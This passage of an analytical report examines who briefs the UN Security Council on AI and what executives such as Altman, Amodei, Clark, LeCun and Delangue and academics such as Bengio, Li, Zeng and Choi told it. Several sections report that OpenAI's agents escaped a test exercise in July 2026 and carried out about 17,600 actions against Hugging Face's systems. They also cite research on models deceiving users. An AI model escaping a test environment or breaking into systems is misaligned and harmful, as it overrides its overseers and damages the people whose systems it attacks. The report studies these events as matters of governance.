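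A second article by the same journalist, published less than an hour and a half later, complicates this account. *Dario Amodei and Sam Altman to brief UN Security Council on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a meeting programme, seen by Bloomberg, that listed Bengio and the three Western executives. It also says that DeepSeek and Moonshot had been invited to make statements, apparently on the word of a spokesperson for OpenAI, a competitor of both companies.

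Chinese media still expected both firms on the day. Red Star News (红星新闻) reported in its headline, *联合国安理会将讨论AI安全问题，中美AI巨头公司受邀出席* (2026), that American and Chinese AI giants had been invited. Zhang (2026), in *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*, a report for the state-run Global Times, quoted Chinese experts who saw the news as a sign of China's growing role in AI governance. Zhang cited Reuters, so that article adds no independent confirmation.

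Neither company seems to have spoken. Xinhua's Chinese and English reports mention no Chinese company, though a state agency would have had good reason to report one. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) also counted executives from three companies. No public evidence shows whether France invited the Chinese firms and they declined, or whether it offered them something less than a briefing.

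The absence matters because any international limit on frontier models would also have to work in China. The Council heard China's position from its ambassador, but did not hear what a Chinese laboratory knows about its own models or what outside testing it would accept.

### Why listen to companies at all

The most obvious reason to choose company executives is that they know things nobody else does. An August article in Fortune (2026), which argues for a US bill to create independent verification, notes that most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the companies that build the models. Companies also spend months observing how a model behaves before the public can use it. In the incidents of July 2026, for example, OpenAI knew how it had set up the exercise from which its models escaped, and Hugging Face knew what the models did inside its systems. A professor could learn about either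 only from the companies or from someone they had told.

Governments are at a disadvantage in choosing briefers. Guterres told the Council in 2023 that there was a "huge skills gap" in governments on AI and that the private sector's lead had few parallels in other strategic technologies. Clark, speaking from the industry's side, said that without an agreed way to test frontier models, companies have an information advantage whenever they deal with governments.

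Executives may not share everything they know in a public meeting, though. Lawyers and communications staff have probably reviewed the statement an executive reads, and the invitation gives the Council no right to see test results or internal reports. If members want to learn about unreleased systems, a private dialogue like the one of 2 September 2026 seems better than a webcast meeting.

Executives can also act on what they recommend. Altman, unlike Bengio, can stop a training run at OpenAI, and the company did pause training of its most advanced models around the time of the meeting, according to a spokesperson. Amodei had published an essay on 12 September asking AI companies to improve their models more slowly and to give independent evaluators continuous access. Altman and Elon Musk publicly backed the request. A diplomat who wants to know whether such a slowdown could last has good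 reason to question the people who would have to carry it out.

Company executives also speak on the record. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Altman told members companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe. Legislators, journalists and employees can compare OpenAI's later conduct with that statement. This accountability is modest, because briefers do not speak under oath, members seldom question them closely, and the Council has no penalty for companies that drop their promises.

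Company heads also gain less from briefing the Council than almost anyone else would, because they can already get their views to governments. ABC News reported that Altman and the heads of Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were expected at a White House dinner with China's president, Xi Jinping, the day after the briefing. A hospital administrator whose systems an AI agent has broken into probably doesn't have that kind of access.

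### What the companies stand to gain

Four days after the French meeting, ABC News published *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), in which Garance Burke of the Associated Press asked what AI companies gain by warning that their products are dangerous. Burke interviewed experts, analysts and former government evaluators, and concluded that the companies seemed to want public favour and a hand in setting the terms of their own oversight. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and the US midterm elections were weeks away.

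Sarah Shoker, a former leader of OpenAI's geopolitics team now at the University of California, Berkeley, objected to the choice of subject because she thinks talk of extinction draws attention away from existing dangers, above all military systems that are "already used to kill people". The article also lists mass surveillance, the environmental impact of data centres and uncontrolled hacking incidents among the subjects that companies would rather avoid.

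Shoker's criticism of the Council's meeting is only partly right. France chose the topics, and Barrot himself cited the hacking incidents, so the companies did not keep those off the agenda. The criticism is stronger on military AI, because the three executives came from firms whose public warnings concerned other dangers, and no speaker was there to press the issue. The Council did discuss military AI at other meetings, in 2025 and again that November.

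*Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI’s controlled* (2026), a shortened version of the same report in Hürriyet Daily News, quotes Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the financial data firm PitchBook, who saw a commercial strategy. Rolfes argued that by presenting themselves as the safest choice, the largest companies attract investors and suppliers of computing power, which leaves smaller rivals short of both. He called the result "a wall or a moat". A reputation for caution would be enough to produce this effect without any new law, and a public appearance before the Security Council presumably helps to build one.

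An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the firm had been calling for regulation for several years. Liz Bourgeois, speaking for OpenAI, pointed to the pause in training and said that safe development "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves". OpenAI representatives had also told reporters that independent auditors should check the laboratories if the government would not regulate them.

The record supports Anthropic's reply. In July 2023, long before any share sale was in prospect, Clark told the Council that the world could not leave AI to private companies and asked governments to invest in testing. So the listing cannot be the origin of the message, although it may explain some of the emphasis. OpenAI's answer is harder to assess without knowing the pause's length, its scope and the conditions for ending it.

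A warning can also hurt the company, because regulators and plaintiffs can quote it and some customers will take it seriously. That makes it less likely that executives give warnings purely as marketing, but they may believe what they say and still choose the remedies that suit them.

LeCun's 2024 briefing is the clearest case of a briefer's advice overlapping with his employer's interests. He told the Council that the basic models underlying AI products must be free and open source, which was also Meta's strategy, and reported 650 million downloads of Llama, Meta's family of such models. But everyone in the room knew he worked for Meta and could discount his advice accordingly.

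The same reasoning partly supports the French line-up. Delangue's company depends on the free sharing of models, so he had reason to resist any rule that only a few closed laboratories could meet. He also ran the company that OpenAI's models had broken into. Three executives with partly opposed interests are a safer source than one executive, or three with the same interests. But all three would lose from some measures, such as a long halt to AI development, so their agreement that a measure is impractical should carry less weight than their agreement that a danger is real.

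### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it. The economist George Stigler set out the classic version of the idea in 1971, arguing that industries tend to acquire regulation and shape it to benefit themselves. Licensing rules, for instance, can protect existing firms by making it expensive to enter the market.

In AI, the charge has two opposing versions. One is that the leading companies want strict rules because smaller rivals could not afford to comply. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner accuses Anthropic of trying to shut out such rivals by endorsing liability costs, disclosure laws and limits on chip exports. It cites David Sacks, the investor who advised President Trump on AI. The other version is that companies ask for regulation in general, then push for weak rules that they largely control.

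Whether the evidence supports the first version depends on the rule. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, which Anthropic endorsed, puts its heaviest duties on developers with revenue above $500 million a year, so those duties don't fall on the start-ups the law supposedly shuts out. Limits on exporting advanced chips to China do directly hamper competitors, and would hurt companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, which the Council has not heard from.

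The best argument for the second version is about staff. Tech Policy Press, an American publication on technology and democracy, warns that enforcement will be ineffective if the only people able to audit AI systems work for the regulated companies. Its example is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests models. The center relies on voluntary agreements with developers and describes itself as the industry's primary point of contact in government.

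In 2023, Clark himself told members that without investment in independent ways to measure AI systems, the world risked regulatory capture and "handing over the future to a narrow set of private-sector actors". Companies rarely warn public bodies about the power of companies. A cynic would reply that rules built around testing suit Anthropic, which already tests its models. Even if they do, that doesn't make the recommendation bad advice.

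Briefers can influence the early stage when governments decide which AI dangers deserve attention and which remedies sound reasonable. The Security Council has no AI rules for anyone to shape in their own favor, but by the time diplomats draft a text in the General Assembly or at home, phrases such as "common standards for frontier AI" may already seem neutral. This influence is real but hard to detect, because a government that adopts a company's proposal may have reached the same view by itself.

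A company may lobby in private for something its executives don't mention in public. In June 2023, a month before the Council's first AI meeting, Time magazine published documents showing that OpenAI had pressed European officials not to treat its general-purpose systems as high-risk under the EU's AI law. Altman was publicly calling for regulation at the time. Wanting regulation is compatible with wanting it to be lighter, but if Altman had briefed the Council, it would have heard only the call for regulation.

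### Academics have their own difficulties

A professor who briefs the Council usually has no shares at stake and can criticise a company by name. However, university researchers rarely see a model's training data or the incidents that a company deals with internally, though they can test the model once it is on sale, and sometimes earlier if the developer agrees.

Academic researchers have interests too. Li asked the Council for public investment in AI and a multilateral research institute. Choi asked for money for risky science, fellowships and shared computing, and Bengio asked for much more research into safe AI. These may be excellent ideas, and proposing them isn't corrupt, but each would direct money towards institutions like the speaker's own.

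Philanthropic funding can connect a researcher to AI companies. LawZero's early backers included Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer and investor who has long funded work on AI risk and also led Anthropic's first large funding round. The connection does little to explain Bengio's views, since he was giving warnings before LawZero existed and AI companies have often not welcomed them. But it illustrates how few funders of AI safety have no stake in AI.

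Academics also disagree with one another about basic matters. LeCun and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for work on the same methods. In December 2024 LeCun told the Council there was no evidence that current AI posed an existential risk. Nine months later Bengio told it that AI might one day operate irreversibly outside anyone's control. A president who chooses one of them as a briefer is to some extent choosing what the Council hears about AI's risks.

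Their disagreement reflects a wide division in the field. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The survey took place in late 2023, before the agents behind the 2026 incidents existed, but it still shows that a single professor cannot represent the whole field and that a worried professor would not be an unusual choice.

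Bengio is a partial exception because of his official roles. When he spoke in 2025, he was chairing the International AI Safety Report, which has more than 100 expert contributors and sets out where they disagree. A speaker can use such a report to give members the range of opinion in the field, if he keeps his own view separate.

### What studies of industry influence have measured

Research has measured the ties between academic AI researchers and companies better than it has shown their effects. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, 2023) found that about 21% of new AI PhDs from North American universities went into industry in 2004, and nearly 70% did in 2020. Industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. The share of papers at leading AI conferences with industry co-authors rose from 22% in 2000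 to 38% in 2020.

These figures support inviting companies, which have the models and most of the new specialists. They also weaken the idea that academia provides an independent check, because many professors train students for industry and need its computing power.

Technology companies also fund researchers who stay at universities. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, 2021) searched the public records of computer science professors at Stanford, Berkeley, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Toronto. Among AI faculty with identifiable funding, more than half had received money from large technology companies. The share may be lower elsewhere, since these four universities are rich and close to the industry, but two of the Council's four academic briefers came from one of these universities.

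Neither study shows that industry money changes what researchers conclude, but there is better evidence from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Andreas Lundh and colleagues, 2017) pooled 75 papers comparing drug and device studies by source of funding. Studies sponsored by manufacturers reached favourable overall conclusions about 34% more often than the others, and the usual measures of study quality did not explain the gap. AI research may differ, but the result is a reason to ask even plainly honest briefers about their funding.

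Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The channel of industry influence they named most often was agenda-setting (15 experts), followed by advocacy (13), academic capture (10) and control of information (9). They worried mainly that influence would lead to missing or weak regulation, or to rules that favour some goals over others. Of these channels, agenda-setting most resembles a Council briefing. The interviews record informed opinion, however, and can't establish how often such influence occurs.

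Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, used published records for *Byte by byte* (2023) to count senior European Commission officials' meetings on AI that year. Of the 97 meetings it found, 84 were with industry and its trade associations, 12 with civil society groups and one with academics. The Security Council's record looks balanced by comparison, since executives made five of the ten appearances there and academics had a far larger share than in Brussels.

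## What company executives told the Council

Five company executives have briefed the Council on AI. Each described what AI systems could already do, offered a prediction or warning, and asked governments for something. Outsiders can check claims about existing systems immediately, but they can check predictions only later. Even if the facts behind a request are right, the request still has to be judged on its merits.

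In 2023 Jack Clark of Anthropic asked mainly for better ways to test AI. Three years later his colleague Dario Amodei proposed an international ban on using AI to make biological weapons and said that Anthropic would slow down if it had to. Yann LeCun, who spoke between the two, wanted governments to keep regulation from hindering freely available models.

### Jack Clark, 2023: testing first

Clark began with research that the company DeepMind had published a decade earlier on teaching an AI system to play old video games such as Space Invaders. According to the United Nations press release on the meeting, he said that by 2023 developers were using the same techniques to build systems that beat military pilots in simulated air combat and designed parts of computer chips.

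Clark gave two reasons why AI could threaten peace and stability. People can misuse it, since a system that helps biologists understand disease might also help someone build a biological weapon. AI is also unpredictable, because users find purposes that the developer did not foresee and the system may later behave erratically. He presented both as possibilities and did not say when they might occur. Amodei was much more specific a week later, when he warned a US Senate subcommittee that AI might let many more people carry out large biological attacks within two or three years.

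Clark's main forecast was that companies would continue to define how AI developed because they had the computers, data and money. That forecast has proved correct.

He asked governments to work together, build up their own expertise and make the development of powerful AI "a shared endeavour across all parts of society". He also wanted the international community to develop tests for AI systems' capabilities, potential misuses and safety flaws. The European Union, China and the United States already emphasised safety testing in their policy proposals, he noted, but nobody had agreed on standards or best practices for it. He thought sensible regulation had to start with the ability to measure a system, and that ambitious policies would fail without it.

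Clark does not appear to have promised anything on Anthropic's behalf. Three days after the meeting, Anthropic and six other American companies made voluntary commitments to the US government at the White House, including internal and external testing of their models before release. The Council had no part in these commitments.

### Yann LeCun, 2024: free and open models

LeCun spent most of his briefing arguing for open models, which he called "open source", the usual term for software whose code anyone may use and change. The developer of an open model publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download, run and modify it.

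LeCun explained that companies make AI products by first training a foundation model on an enormous amount of material and then fine-tuning it, or training it further for a particular purpose. He expected people to get nearly all their information through AI assistants one day, so he wanted many different assistants that reflected many cultures and values. He said this required free and open foundation models, with data centres around the world sharing the work of training them.

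LeCun's statements about existing systems were mostly reassuring. According to the verbatim record, he said that current AI did not understand the physical world, had no persistent memory and could not "really reason or plan". He thought it posed no significantly greater threat than search engines or textbooks, and that predictions of a flood of AI-made disinformation had been overblown. He also said that open platforms had historically been more secure than proprietary ones. Nineteen months later, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which makes his remark about planning hard to sustain for newer systems.

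LeCun's forecasts were bolder than Clark's. He said that open foundation models would inevitably dominate, and that AI would at some point match and surpass human intellectual abilities. In the printed record, he says that "over the next decade or two" superintelligent systems would obey people and remain under control. That wording limits the reassurance to twenty years, but he more likely meant that such systems would take a decade or two to arrive and would then obey. On either reading, the reassurance depended on guardrails that would shape the systems' behaviour much as unbreakable laws would shape people's.

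He made two requests:

- Governments should cooperate to collect cultural material, provide AI supercomputers in several regions and agree on a way of jointly training a free, open and universal foundation model.
- They should unify their regulations so that these do not hinder the development and use of open foundation models.

LeCun said that foundation models must undergo rigorous testing, including red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. But he did not ask for a new body or rule to ensure this.

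He also did not promise that Meta would keep publishing its models. In July 2025, seven months after the briefing, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would have to be careful about which models it released openly. This broke no commitment to the Council, but it shows that a chief scientist's statement of principle does little to bind the company.

### Sam Altman, 2026: standards and incident reports

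News reports quote only extracts from the 2026 speeches. These extracts establish what the executives asked for, but if a point is missing from them, that is weak evidence that the speaker didn't make it.

Altman spoke more about AI's risks than its capabilities. "We could lose control of the future to AI," he told the members, according to *Heads of artificial intelligence firms tell UN Security Council*, an Associated Press report published on the website of the Utah broadcaster KSL. Open Magazine's *Sam Altman, Dario Amodei Urge AI Safeguards at UN* (2026) reports his warning that increasingly autonomous systems could outpace institutions, concentrate power and make decisions that people no longer understand. He described alignment, the work of making AI act according to human intentions and values, as a practical requirement for staying in control.

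These are warnings about what could happen, and the reports give no dates for them. Newtalk's *Anthropic執行長：為確保AI安全 必要時將放慢腳步* (2026), which carries an AFP news agency report, adds that he expected AI development might accelerate greatly. Altman had been more exact in New Delhi that February, when he predicted that by 2028 more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside them, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). That speech is more useful for judging his forecasting, though it is unclear how to measure intellectual capacity.

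His requests to governments were specific about information and vague about institutions. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) lists them:

- international standards for AI
- "accurate and speedy" reporting of incidents
- secure channels through which governments and companies can share information about safety incidents

The standards were presumably the benchmarks for capabilities and safeguards that OpenAI had described to reporters beforehand. Altman also wanted democratic processes and accountable governments to shape the most important decisions about AI, which he said "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". Reuters quoted him telling the Council that countries that compete and dislike each other had cooperated over powerful technologies before, and he thought they should do so again.

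It is unclear who would write the standards or receive the reports. Altman had given two different answers earlier in the year. In New Delhi, he proposed a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends inspectors to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons and can report violations to the Security Council. In a July article for the Financial Times, he instead proposed a US-led forum. It would set standards, assess capabilities and risks, and make AI available to countries and companies that took part and followed the rules, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026).

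An agency on the nuclear model would probably need nearly every state as a member, while the forum would be led by one state and would reward compliance with access to AI. Altman's reported requests in September fit either plan. That made them easier for a divided Council to consider, but they didn't address which plan to choose, the question on which its members would be most likely to disagree.

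### Dario Amodei, 2026: a narrow ban and a way to check

Amodei used his own company as an example of AI's progress. He said that four years earlier, AI could barely write a line of code or solve a high school mathematics problem, and added, "Today, it writes most of the code at Anthropic." *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reports that Anthropic announced the same day that its model Claude had discovered a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the molecular machinery scientists use to edit genes. Amodei called the finding preliminary.

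If progress continued at that rate for one or two years, or perhaps less, he expected AI to reach what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". He had used the phrase in a 2024 essay to describe millions of copies of a model that is more capable than a Nobel laureate in most fields and works much faster than people. He wrote then that such AI could arrive as early as 2026. By January 2026 he thought powerful AI could be two years away, according to Semafor. His forecast to the Council was close to his January forecast and somewhat later than the earliest date in his 2024 essay. He gave all of these dates as possibilities or on the condition that progress continued, so none has clearly proved wrong.

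Amodei described AI as the most important issue in global security. He worried about misuse, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, and about models advancing beyond their developers' ability to control them. He argued that the Security Council should consider both dangers, not only economic or technology ministries. He added that AI, "if managed poorly", could put humanity as a whole at risk.

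KSL gives his main requests:

- States should agree not to let AI build biological weapons.
- They should work out how to verify what AI models are capable of doing.
- They should establish common standards for testing, and for dealing with loss of control and misuse.

He also proposed mechanisms for reporting serious AI incidents, according to Open Magazine.

Amodei offered the ban as an example of a narrow agreement that states could start with. No government openly defends biological weapons, so this is a sensible place to look for consensus. But the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already forbids its members to develop such weapons, with or without AI. A new ban would add little unless it went further, for example by obliging governments to make AI developers test their models and stop them from giving dangerous help. The reports do not show whether Amodei had a ban of that kind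 in mind.

The request for verification is harder to meet. The 1972 convention has no inspection system, and negotiations to create one collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. An AI model is easier to examine than a laboratory in one respect, because testers can work remotely. But a state would still need to know which models exist and whether the version it tested is the one in use.

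Amodei had asked for more in a June essay, arguing that third parties should have to test models for several kinds of risk and that governments should have the power to "block or deter deployment" of models with unacceptable risks, Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models* reports. His reported requests to the UN include common tests but no consequences for a model that fails, perhaps because the Council is unlikely to regulate individual products. Without consequences, a testing standard would leave the company to decide whether to release a model, unless national law provided otherwise.

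### Clément Delangue, 2026: the view from the company that was attacked

Delangue spoke last, over a poor video link, and could describe an attack by AI agents as a victim of one. *Clément Delangue tells UN Security Council open-source AI helps defenders* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents carried out about 17,600 actions against the systems of his company, Hugging Face.

He said that when his staff tried to use leading closed models to respond, the models' safeguards hindered them because the safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. People can use a closed model only through its owner's service and under the owner's restrictions. Hugging Face instead used Nvidia's adapted version of GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai.

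Delangue concluded from this that the biggest risk was "asymmetry of powerful AI". He meant that powerful AI is unevenly spread among companies and among countries, and that attackers may have better access to it than defenders. He proposed open tools as the remedy because he considered them less restricted, better for privacy and far cheaper.

He also said that Hugging Face was the first company to publicly disclose an attack by autonomous agents, and that similar incidents had happened inside frontier laboratories months earlier. OpenAI has confirmed that its agents were involved in one earlier incident, at RubyGems, which distributes software for the Ruby programming language.

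Because of that history, he asked for stronger global standards for monitoring AI systems and disclosing incidents, including mandatory sharing of full agent traces. A trace is the step-by-step log of an agent's work, including the commands it ran and the results it got back. Investigators can use it to see how an agent escaped a test environment and what it accessed afterwards, without relying on the developer's summary.

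Accounts differ on how much he asked for. Goodtech's *« Le danger, c'est l'asymétrie »* (2026), an article on a French site that favours open-source software, says he demanded that developers publish these traces, and adds that essential infrastructure should not rely on closed systems. The article mixes his speech with its own argument against closed laboratories, so the narrower request in Stanciuc's report is safer to attribute to him.

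Delangue used part of his time to object to frightening stories about AI, arguing that human-like descriptions and science-fiction images feed public fear and lead to poor decisions. In these accounts, he made no dated forecast and did not commit Hugging Face to anything, such as checking the models it hosts for dangerous capabilities.

### How far the later speakers went beyond Clark

The executives' description of the danger changed most between 2023 and 2026. In 2023 Clark spoke of threats to peace, security and global stability, while the academic beside him raised human extinction. In 2026 the heads of two leading developers told the Council that people might lose control of AI, and Amodei spoke of a risk to humanity as a whole. Stanciuc notes that both could point to incidents at their own companies, including four that Anthropic had reported that summer.

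Anthropic had put much of this in writing before the summer's incidents. In its statement on the February 2025 Paris AI summit, it named misuse by non-state groups and the autonomous risks of powerful AI as major security dangers. It also cited its own research showing that models can deceive users and pursue unintended goals if developers do not train them very carefully. Amodei was therefore giving the Council an established company position, though recent events gave it more force.

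The executives also asked for more over time. Clark wanted governments to learn how to test AI systems. Amodei still wanted common tests, but he also asked for a prohibition and a way to verify capabilities across borders. All three executives in 2026 wanted some form of incident reporting. Clark had less reason to raise this, because models in 2023 could do far less by themselves.

Clark, however, asked for more on who should build AI than the executives who spoke after him. He said that the world could not leave the development of AI solely to companies, and he wanted governments to build up their own capacities. Altman said that laboratories could not make the most important decisions alone, and Amodei said that managing the risks was bigger than any one company. A government could satisfy Altman and Amodei by setting rules and receiving reports while the same few firms kept building every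 frontier model. That would not make development the shared endeavour that Clark described.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* that Bengio proposed compulsory licences for frontier models at the 2026 meeting. None of the three executives at that meeting is reported to have asked for them.

### Open models and the size of the danger

LeCun and Amodei seem to contradict each other about existential risk partly because they were discussing AI at different times. LeCun was talking about the AI of December 2024, and Amodei mainly about systems he expected within a year or two of September 2026. Their real disagreement was over control. Both expected AI to surpass people, but LeCun was confident that guardrails would keep such systems obedient, while Amodei thought developers could lose control of them.

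Delangue, in contrast, saw the main danger in AI's unequal distribution rather than its power, though he accepted that AI agents can do harm, having just been attacked by some. His view supports wider access to strong models, while the view that capability itself is the danger supports restricting it. Wider access helps defenders if they suffer because only a few companies hold strong models, but it increases the number of people who might try to make a pathogen if a model can guide them through it.

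Open release makes the second problem harder to manage. A company that runs a closed model can refuse requests, watch for misuse and withdraw the model. Once a developer has published a model's parameters, users can train the refusals out of their own copies, and the developer cannot recall those copies. A strict version of Amodei's biological weapons ban could therefore prevent the open release of any model with enough knowledge of biology, whatever its built-in safeguards. LeCun had asked governments to avoid this kind of hindrance.

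Hugging Face's experience is good evidence that, during an emergency, safeguards can fail the people they should protect. It is weaker evidence that open models favour defenders overall, because attackers can download them too. Developers of closed models might also solve the problem by giving vetted security teams versions that refuse less, although a small company may not have been vetted before it is attacked.

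The executives differed less on the concentration of power. Altman said that no person, company or country should be able to use the most powerful models "to impose their worldview on everyone else". LeCun had told the Council that many governments would not accept a handful of companies controlling what their citizens read and see. LeCun and Delangue wanted to make the models themselves widely available. Altman proposed democratic control over the companies that have them, which would require much less of a company whose most capable models are closed.

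Altman and Delangue also differed, though less openly, on incident reports. Altman's secure channels would let companies and governments exchange sensitive details without revealing unfixed weaknesses to attackers. Delangue's full traces would give investigators more to check, but they can contain passwords, customers' data and methods that others could copy. One workable rule might be to send the full trace quickly to a trusted authority and publish an edited version later. The two men did not discuss this before the Council, since each read a separate statement.

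### Promises to slow down

In 2026, executives told the Council for the first time what their own companies would do. Their statements leave much unspecified. The last column below lists evidence that would show a company acting on them.

| Company | What its chief executive told the Council | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | It will slow down as much as necessary to make each technology it releases safe | Anthropic delays or cancels a release for a stated safety reason, using criteria it published beforehand |
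| Anthropic | It tests every model for dangerous capabilities and publishes its risk reports | Each new model has a report detailed enough for outside experts to challenge |
| OpenAI | It has slowed down on its own before and will do so again | OpenAI gives the dates, scope and ending conditions of a slowdown while competitors continue |
| OpenAI | Developers should avoid building systems whose safety they cannot adequately assure | OpenAI stops or redesigns a project because its safety evidence falls short |

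Amodei said "We will slow down as much as necessary", and his test was whether each successive technology Anthropic releases is "actually safe". The promise covers releases but does not clearly cover training a model or using it inside the company, although Claude's incidents that summer happened during tests. It also leaves Anthropic to decide what is safe and how much delay is necessary, so if the company never slowed down, it could say that slowing had not been necessary.

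Altman's promise has a similar gap. He told the Council that beating other companies was no reason for rash decisions and that OpenAI did not consider itself locked into a race that prevented it from slowing. According to Newtalk, he also said that the industry must not use the size of AI's benefits as a reason to take excessive risks or refuse to slow down. In these statements, Altman rejects two excuses for carrying on but does not say what discovery would make OpenAI stop.

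Both companies had called for a slower pace, yet both released new models in the week before the meeting, as ABC News pointed out. The releases did not break their promise, which was to slow down only if they recognised a threat. But an ordinary release schedule can look the same whether a company is keeping that promise or ignoring it.

Anthropic had earlier made a more exact commitment. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first released in September 2023, required stronger safeguards at specified levels of capability, and the original version committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause in February 2026. Seven months later, Amodei publicly returned to the general idea when he spoke to the Council, but he didn't give thresholds that would let others judge when it applied.

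Companies' earlier assurances also give governments reason to ask for detail. By February 2025 more than 16 frontier AI companies had committed to follow safety and security plans, according to Anthropic's Paris statement. Barrot later stressed that the incidents of summer 2026 happened even though OpenAI and Anthropic had promised to secure their models better. The incidents do not prove bad faith, since a company can follow its plan and still have an accident, but they show that a promise to be careful is a poor substitute for knowing which safeguards were in place and why they failed.

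A company that slows down alone may also lose customers and staff to one that does not. Amodei acknowledged the limits of acting alone when he told the Council that the risks had a global scale "regardless of what we do". But competitors who agree to hold back products risk breaking competition law. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already facing an antitrust lawsuit in the United States when the Council met, and Open Magazine covered it under a headline about whether the issue was AI safety or collusion.

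## What academic researchers told the Council

Four academics briefed the Council a total of five times between 2023 and 2026. They offered explanations and proposals, but could not promise to slow AI development because they had no frontier models of their own. Yi Zeng, who spoke first, told the Council that AI was not truly intelligent but might still cause human extinction. Yoshua Bengio, who spoke twice, worried most about AI that nobody can control. Fei-Fei Li and Yejin Choi mainly wanted more people and countries to have the means to build AI.

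### Yi Zeng, 2023: tools without understanding

According to the United Nations record, Zeng told the Council that all current AI, including generative AI, consisted of "information-processing tools" that seemed intelligent but had no real understanding. He concluded that people could not trust such tools to make decisions as responsible agents, and that generative AI could assist human judgement but should never replace it. He also objected to chatbots that write "I think", because there is no "I" in the model and the phrase misleads people about what they are dealing with.

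He applied this reasoning to three kinds of decision:

- AI should not directly make life-and-death decisions, and people must keep control of all weapons that use it.
- AI should not conduct negotiations between countries, because it might exploit and amplify human weaknesses such as deception and distrust.
- People should always make the final decision on using nuclear weapons, and be responsible for it.

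Zeng also wanted human control of weapons to work in practice. Control is only nominal if an officer approves targets faster than anyone could check them. Zeng warned about cognitive overload, which occurs when a machine gives its operator more information than a person can take in.

He then said that both near-term and long-term AI could cause human extinction. In the near term, he said, people have no protection against an AI system that exploits their weaknesses, and such a system would not know what death is. In the long term, nobody has given a superintelligent system a practical reason to protect humankind, and finding one might take decades.

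His evidence was weak. He mentioned research finding that most AI projects supporting the UN's development goals dealt with education and health care, and very few with biodiversity, climate or peace. He also described a program that finds similarities among World Heritage Sites. Neither has much to do with extinction, and on that subject he cited only preliminary research suggesting that people may need to change how they treat one another and other species.

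Zeng asked the Council to consider a working group on AI for peace and security. Of the academics' proposals, this would have been the easiest for the Council to carry out by itself, because the Charter lets it create subsidiary bodies. He expected experts to reach consensus more easily than diplomats. At later briefings, however, the Council's expert guests disagreed about whether AI posed an existential risk, which gives reason to doubt that expectation.

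### Fei-Fei Li, 2024: public money for AI

According to the United Nations record of the December 2024 meeting, Li said that training AI systems takes so much computing and data that a few very large corporations and selected countries do much of the innovating. She called their view "one needed perspective" but wanted others too. She said governments should therefore build up a public AI sector by paying for basic research, education and places where countries can work together. She asked them to see AI as "a strategic asset to invest in" as well as a technology to regulate.

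Her example was the National AI Research Resource pilot, an American programme that gives researchers access to computing and government data. She wanted a similar programme worldwide, which would be hard to fund. In 2023 a US government task force put the cost of the full American programme at $2.6 billion over six years, whereas Meta alone spent more than $35 billion on capital investments in 2024. Public money on the American scale could support university research and independent testing, but it would not pay for a public rival to the leading companies.

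Li's second proposal was a multilateral AI research institute, a network of research centres in different countries that would pool their resources and set global norms for developing AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the Maintenance of International Peace and Security* (Li, 2024), the written version of her speech, links to a white paper in which her own Stanford institute argues for the idea. She wanted the norms to be based on democratic values, which could be a reason to leave China out or for China to stay away, but she did not say which countries could join.

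Li connected this to the Council's work by saying that equal access to AI is a matter of global stability. Minutes earlier, Guterres had similarly warned that a world of AI haves and have-nots would be permanently unstable. Neither described a conflict that unequal access to AI had caused or worsened. The claim is plausible, since large gaps in wealth and technology can cause resentment, but Li gave the Council no way to judge how much AI adds to those gaps.

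Li named biased algorithms, disinformation and the misuse of autonomous systems as dangers of AI, and said researchers still had much to learn about their scale and effects. She did not discuss loss of control, though LeCun had just dismissed existential risk from current AI.

Li told members that she had recently focused on spatial intelligence, meaning AI that perceives and interacts with three-dimensional spaces. World Labs, the company she ran, also works on this. In a footnote to her written text, she listed her university posts, a charity and three academies and said she spoke as an individual, but left out the company. A small developer could benefit from the public computing she asked for, although her proposals were aimed at universities and poorer countries.

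### Yejin Choi, 2025: smaller models and more builders

Choi also described the concentration of AI in a few companies and countries, but she blamed it on a scientific choice. According to the automatic United Nations transcript of the 2025 debate, she said the field had converged on scaling, which means making AI better by using ever more data and computing. Scaling had produced impressive results, she said, but few institutions could afford it. She argued that when most of the world cannot experiment at the frontier, science loses ideas that might have changed its direction.

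Public investment alone would not solve this, because poorer countries would still be paying to take part in an expensive race. Choi therefore wanted AI that learns from far less data, adapts through interaction and recognises what it does not know. She compared it to children, who acquire common sense by observing the world rather than by reading endless text from the internet.

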